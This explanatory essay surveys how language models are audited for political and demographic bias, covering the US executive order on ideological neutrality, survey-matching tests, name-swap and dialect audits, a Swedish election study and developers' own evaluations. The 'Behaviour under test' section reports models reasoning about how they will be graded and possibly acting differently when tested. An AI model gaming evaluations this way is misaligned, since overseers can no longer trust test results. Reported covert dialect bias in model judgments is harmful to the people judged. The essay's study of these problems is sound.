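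### The American order on ideological neutrality

The United States government has set a standard for the language models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells federal agencies to buy only models built according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

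One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. People with very different politics can agree that such pictures are inaccurate. The order's definition of DEI is much more contentious, because it includes "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study both, so a truthful answer about them might have to discuss evidence that some people consider dogma. DEI is also the only dogma the order names, which is odd in a definition of neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restated the principle in December without the words "such as DEI".

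Neither document sets a standard for training data. Under the December guidance, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask about pretraining and post-training, or request the results of the developer's own bias tests. The guidance doesn't require any test or set a pass rate. It expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

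Because the order bans "intentionally" encoding judgements, it could be stricter on correcting a corpus's political slant than on the slant itself. A developer who trains on left-leaning web text without trying to influence the model's politics has arguably encoded nothing on purpose, while one who deliberately adds conservative documents to balance it might have to disclose that choice. An agency could still object to the answers the first developer's model gives.

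The order remains in force, but agencies now word its requirements differently. In a memo of 20 October 2026, the defence department called compliance mandatory and supplied contract language that repeats the two principles, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. By contrast, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" from its new contract clause, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design and train models that answer factual questions accurately. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, and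 a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

| | China's standard | US order and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Generative AI services offered to the public | Language models bought by federal agencies |
| Values | 31 listed risks, beginning with violations of "socialist core values" | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
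| Test of training data | Manual sample and software check | None |
| Pass rate for training data | 96% by hand and 98% by software | None |
| If a developer falls short | It may not use the source or data | The agency can end the contract and charge the developer for removing the model |

China's standard is much easier to audit against, because two assessors can apply the same list and thresholds and compare results. It does badly on Gabriel's other tests. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and the Ministry of Public Security's research institute helped draft it, but people whose writing it excludes have little chance to object, since objecting could itself count as harming the national image.

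The American standard is vaguer but has less authority over companies. A company that rejects it can still sell its model to anyone except the government. But a company that accepts it may not want to train a separate model for the government, in which case other users would get the government's preferences too. The GSA also changed its wording after two rounds of public comment, in which several people criticised the term "unbiased AI principles". Much of the critical feedback came from industry. Members of the public who will receive answers from these models could also comment, but contractors had far more reason to read the draft.

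## Auditing the model's outputs instead

The American rules set a test for a model's answers but none for its training data. Many researchers and companies also judge models by their answers. In an output audit, they give a trained model chosen questions or tasks and compare its responses with a standard. The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describes the aim as understanding a system "without direct access to the internals of that system" (quoted in Scheffler, 2026, *Opening AI's black box*).

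### What an output audit adds

The most obvious advantage of auditing outputs is that anyone with an account can question a model, while the training corpora behind most leading models are closed to outsiders. Waight and colleagues took this approach when they compared models' answers across languages.

An output audit also measures what reaches people. A model trained on twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones may still decline to take sides, in which case its users never see the imbalance. Conversely, the student models of Liu and colleagues picked up political leanings from mathematics answers.

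Answers also reflect what developers do after pretraining, including post-training, the system prompt and, in many products, a web search whose results the model reads before it answers. A corpus audit can cover the post-training data but not the system prompt or the search.

### Comparing a model with survey respondents

Some auditors give a model questions that pollsters have already put to people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. It works in four steps:

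1. The researchers give the model a question with its answer options and record the probability of each option.
2. They look up how a group of people, such as Republicans or the over-65s, answered the same question.
3. They measure the distance between the two sets of percentages, counting how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move to make them equal.
4. They convert the distance to a score and average it over all the questions.

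With *N* ordered options, the score for one question is

1 − distance ÷ (*N* − 1),

so 1 is a perfect match. Here is an invented example, about whether a country should admit more immigrants, the same number or fewer:

| | More | Same | Fewer | Match with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 20% | 0% | |
| Democrats | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.8 |
| All respondents | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.6 |
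| Republicans | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.4 |

Santurkar and colleagues found that the models differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal and well-educated respondents, and matched people over 65 poorly.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to many countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys. The model they tested gave answers most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating a question into another language did not reliably bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak it. Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country did bring its answers closer to those of people there, but the answers sometimes reflected stereotypes.

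Both tests use public opinion as the standard. This works better for questions about priorities or tastes than for questions of fact, where a truthful model should sometimes disagree with most of the public.

### Forced choices and changes of wording

Few people give chatbots questionnaires. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined how much this matters for the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements with no neutral option. Earlier researchers had mostly forced models to pick one of the options. Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantially different answers when they weren't forced to choose. The answers also varied with the instruction used to force a choice and with small changes to the statements, and they changed again when the models could write freely. The quiz remains popular, and Maxim Lott's website,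 Tracking AI, gives it to chatbots every day.

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a more recent forced-choice test. Researchers at Convovo, a design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. Local politics made only a limited difference. GPT still picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

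These percentages show the direction of a preference but not its strength, because a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a nearly constant answer. OpenAI also objected that the researchers had used the developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The result still matters to anyone who asks a chatbot for a name, but it is weak evidence about how either model would explain a tax bill.

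An auditor can reduce the problem by asking each question in many ways and reporting how much the answers vary, as Ceron and colleagues did with 72 versions of every statement.

### Changing only the name

Another design keeps a text the same and changes only a name or a group. If the model's response changes systematically, the name must be responsible. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, used this design for what they call the largest bias audit to date, with 1.9 billion data points:

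1. They listed 984 politicians, 1,200 companies, and the world's countries and territories.
2. They chose four tasks for each kind of name, such as judging a country's diplomatic credibility. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences per task, with a blank for the name. In one, X announces an ambitious plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners ask for proof. The right label is "not credible", whether X is Sweden or Algeria.
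3. Sixteen open-weight models labelled every sentence with every name, in English, Russian and Chinese, under four versions of the instructions.
4. The team compared the results for each name with the average for all names.

For the last step, they gave each label a value, positive for desirable labels and negative for undesirable ones. Let *s* be the average value of the labels for a sentence, weighted by the probabilities the model assigned to them. The bias score of a name on that sentence is

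(*s* − average of *s* over all names) ÷ standard deviation of *s* over all names,

where the standard deviation measures how much *s* varies between names. Averaging over sentences and tasks gives the name's overall score.

The team also ran the test on real news articles, tweets and financial texts with the names removed. For one large model, Llama 3 70B before instruction tuning, the correlations between scores from real and artificial text ranged from 0.88 to 0.98.

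Politicians from the centre to the left averaged 0.040, and those on the right and far right averaged −0.052. Donald Trump had the lowest score of any politician, at −0.87, and Jacinda Ardern had the highest, at 0.55. Western industrialised countries averaged 0.277, and the Global South averaged −0.053. But the results depended on the task. Far-right politicians scored slightly higher than the others on leadership, and Israel scored above zero on three tasks but −0.427 on breaches of international law.

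### Model size, instruction tuning and language

Elbouanani and colleagues also compared the average size of the scores, ignoring whether they were positive or negative:

| Comparison | Average size of the scores |
|---|---|
| Larger models | 0.105 |
| Smaller models | 0.076 |
| Before instruction tuning | 0.432 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.346 |
| English | 0.203 |
| Russian | 0.088 |
| Chinese | 0.085 |

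Larger models had stronger biases. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, reduced bias without reversing its direction. Neither effect was large. On a standard scale where 0.2 counts as small, model size had an effect of 0.29 and instruction tuning had an effect of 0.09.

The formula also affects what "stronger" means. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every sentence equal weight, however little the names changed the model's response. Suppose a model gives "not credible" a probability of 97% for Sweden and 99% for Algeria. It labels both correctly, but the two countries can be more than one standard deviation apart. A model that ranks countries in the same order across sentences will get large scores even if its probabilities barely change. Larger models may therefore score higher because they are more consistent, and the scores do not show how often a name would lead to a wrong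 label in practice.

The scores in Russian and Chinese were smaller but followed the same pattern. Russian names scored slightly lower in Russian (−0.031) than in English (0.001), and the team suggests that models carry over associations from English text. Waight and colleagues, however, found that commercial models described China's government more favourably in Chinese. The two results are compatible, because labelling a sentence that contains all the evidence is a very different task from answering an open question about a government. Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reports a result that is also compatible with the high scores for Western countries, because a model can rate Sweden as credible and still criticise its prime minister more freely than a dictator.

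Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that a score may reflect knowledge of the world, such as a company's past scandals, rather than unfairness. Relying on that knowledge is still a mistake in this test, because each sentence already determines the right label.

### Searching everyday decisions for bias

The same design can test AI agents, which act on people's behalf. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 personas that differed in race, gender or politics, and had each one choose between two reasonable actions in an everyday situation. Across 804 combinations of an activity and a characteristic, they found 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. For example, Native American and Pacific Islander personas more often texted somebody instead of using an official form.

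The team was searching for bias and says its total is not an estimate of how common bias is. If a situation produced no significant difference, GPT-5.4 could write up to three replacements. With four attempts and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, up to 19% of the 804 combinations, or about 150, could have yielded a case by luck. Luck could therefore explain many of the 506 cases, but not most of them.

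Alexander and colleagues then paid 500 Americans $3 each to choose which cases most deserved review. Some participants judged the cases by their own stereotypes. In one case, female personas were more likely to set off a siren on meeting a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, but another found it realistic. Public scoring can therefore miss a familiar stereotype because it seems plausible.

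### Dialect as a hidden cue

A model may treat a group fairly when a prompt names it but not when the prompt only hints at it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* by adapting the matched-guise technique, in which linguists play recordings in different dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They gave models tweets in African American English, or versions of them in standard American English, and had the models complete sentences about what the writer was like.

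The models linked African American English to traits such as "lazy" and "dirty". In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted its speakers 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1%. But when a prompt mentioned African Americans directly, the models described them much more positively. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this gap was especially wide in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. Post-training had apparently made their explicit descriptions of the group more positive without removing the negative associations with its dialect.

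Those models are old, but later tests have found the same problem. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American versions worse when given each tweet alone, and worse still when given both versions together, as might happen in a system that ranks job applicants. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias further, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues had found. Additional training to give both versions the same scores helped with some traits, but less reliably in side-by-side comparisons. All three models date from 2024, and other versions of Llama did not show the side-by-side effect consistently, so its size in the newest models is unknown.

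An auditor can draw only limited conclusions from a standard test that names the groups. One question in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering mentions a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old and asks who was forgetful, without giving enough information to tell. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 correctly answered "unknown" to 100% of such questions, with a near-perfect bias score of 0.03%. But *ImplicitBBQ*, which hinted at people's identities instead of naming them, found bias in an earlier Claude model.

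### Writing tasks and the Swedish election

Open-ended tasks are closer to ordinary use. In *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,916 templates based on real chatbot requests, such as requests for a speech or letter about some issue. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted 77 of these templates for the Swedish election of September 2026 and combined them with 107 policy proposals, mostly from popular voting guides. They wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of each request. Six models produced 148,302 responses. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each response as a refusal or placed it on a five-point scale from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it.

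Given neutral requests, GPT wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok differed most from the rest on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 to 2, it scored 1.216 for requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.034.

The team then measured how far each model was from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presented the result as good news about the models' neutrality.

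In the United States, a similar test by Röttger and colleagues had found that every model leaned towards the Democrats. The models may have behaved the same way in both countries, since a text in favour of high taxes and generous welfare could put a model on the left in the United States and near the middle in Sweden. Whether a model counts as centrist depends on which political centre the auditor uses, just as whether something is over-represented in a corpus depends on the auditor's baseline.

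The prompts also reflect choices. Editors of the voting guides chose the issues, and the team gave each one equal weight, so a voter who cares mainly about climate might reach a different ranking. Even the neutral wording may favour one side. The paper's example of a neutral request, to write an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", invites an argument in favour. Such wording could explain why no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. On average, the models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (0.827) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (0.789), although these proposals are politically opposed.

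The scoring has a similar effect. The guides place parties at −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each issue, and the distance is the average gap between a model's position and the party's. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every issue, so its distance from any party would be between 1 and 2. It would look closest to the party with the mildest positions. All the published distances lie between 1.45 and 1.92, so they are little evidence that the models share the views of Sweden's political centre. The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all received the same requests. The team also has not finished its human check of the labels.

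### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

Developers have political reasons to show that their models are neutral. Fortune (2025) observed that Anthropic publicised its results as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias by five faults in an answer:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
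- amplifying the stance in the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue when several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for only one
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason

The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, many of them from the platforms of the main American parties. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model scores the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was most common in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal wording had the strongest effect.

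Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead describes a test of "even-handedness", meaning that a model gives opposing viewpoints equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might ask for an argument in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy, and its partner for an argument in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each pair of answers was equally helpful:

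| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Claude's system prompt includes instructions to be even-handed, so Claude and GPT-5 were not compared under quite the same conditions. Anthropic notes that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores.

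More recent Claude models score higher even without a system prompt. According to the September 2026 system card, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the requests, down from 5.1%.

In both tests, a company's own model did the grading. To check for favouritism, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the answers, and it agreed with Anthropic's grader on even-handedness for 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But agreement between models does not show that they are right, and the two models did not always apply the definition in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The gap between the graders was widest for Llama 4.

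People's judgments may also differ from either model's. Harrison (2025) reports a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics.

Even-handedness is only one kind of neutrality. A model can argue equally well for both sides on request and still favour one when the user has not picked a side. Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test, yet later versions of Grok stood out in the Swedish study and picked Republicans in the midterms. Both the versions and what the tests measure differ, but the Swedish study shows the same contrast within one model. Grok 4.3 followed 93% of the positive requests and 97% of the negative ones, although its answers to neutral requests were the most distinctive of the six models. An auditor who reports a single "political bias score" therefore has to say whether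 it describes the model's behaviour on request or by default.

### Records of real use

Any list of prompts covers a tiny part of what people ask. Anthropic's test mainly concerns American politics and uses one short request at a time. The Swedish team also did not test longer conversations, in which a model may adapt to what the user has already said. Elbouanani and colleagues collected 1.9 billion data points from only 12 labelling tasks, by running thousands of names and sentences through 192 combinations of model, language and instructions.

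A developer can avoid this problem by grading a sample of real conversations. OpenAI did so and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code. If 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased. A billion responses overall could include as many as 100,000 biased ones. Because the estimated rate is so low, a few grading errors could also change it greatly.

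An auditor who studies real conversations can seldom see how the model would have answered the same question from someone else. Outsiders also cannot repeat OpenAI's estimate, because users' conversations are private. An audit of a closed corpus has the same access problem.

### Behaviour under test

Audits with prepared prompts rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it, which has become less safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. It also cautions that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting. These warnings concern safety tests in general, but an abrupt request to argue for one party's healthcare policy could also look like a test.

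A model can do unusually well on a test without recognising it as a test. Anthropic has trained Claude to discuss politics without taking partisan stances, and the company's test measures closely related behaviour. Anthropic published the test so that others could repeat it, but this also lets any developer train a model to pass it. An auditor who wants an independent check should write new prompts, keep some secret and include tasks where politics is only incidental, such as summarising a news story.

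### Finding the cause

An output audit can show that a model is biased but not why. Suppose an audit finds that a model rates speakers of African American English as less intelligent. Their writing may be too rare in the corpus, since many filters disproportionately remove it. The corpus may contain contempt for the dialect, or post-training may have made the bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research showing that reward models, which score answers during post-training, often give higher scores to standard English. Adding more documents in the dialect would address the first cause but might do little about the others.

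In the midterm test, part of the cause may have been the sources the models found online. Both models could search the web, and Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers. A slant that comes from search results can look the same as one the model learned in training.

Auditors can narrow down where a model's preferences came from by testing versions from different stages of training. Elbouanani and colleagues found the same pattern of preferences before and after instruction tuning, which suggests that at least some of it came from pretraining, though they do not attribute it to any particular stage. Such comparisons require access to the earlier versions, and an auditor would still need the corpus to find out which documents mattered.

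### Comparing the two kinds of audit

Output audits are usually cheap. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the Swedish responses would have cost at most about $1,500, the same amount that Alexander and colleagues paid their 500 participants. Large designs are an exception. Elbouanani and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini partly because running the full test on them would have cost too much.

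| | Corpus audit | Output audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What text did the model learn from? | How does the model respond to these prompts? |
| Access needed | The documents, including those that filters removed | An account, or users' conversations for a study of real use |
| Cost | About $1,000 of computing for samples like those of Ceron and colleagues, or $31,000 for a full pass with a small classifier, plus human reading | Often a few thousand dollars, plus human checks, but far more for billions of prompts |
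| Blind spots | Whether the model absorbs a slant, hidden signals in model-generated data, the system prompt and web search | Untested topics and languages, long conversations, different behaviour under test, the cause of a slant |
| Remedy | Add, remove or reweight documents, then retrain | Change the post-training, system prompt or search, then test again |

The remedies on the right are quicker, since a developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon but may need months to retrain a model. They can also be shallow, as post-training was in the models Hofmann and colleagues tested.

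Output audits also go out of date sooner than corpus audits. A corpus stays the same until someone edits it, whereas a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name. Bruinsma and colleagues therefore recorded the exact version and date of every response, and they do not assume a chatbot with the same name will give the same answers in future.
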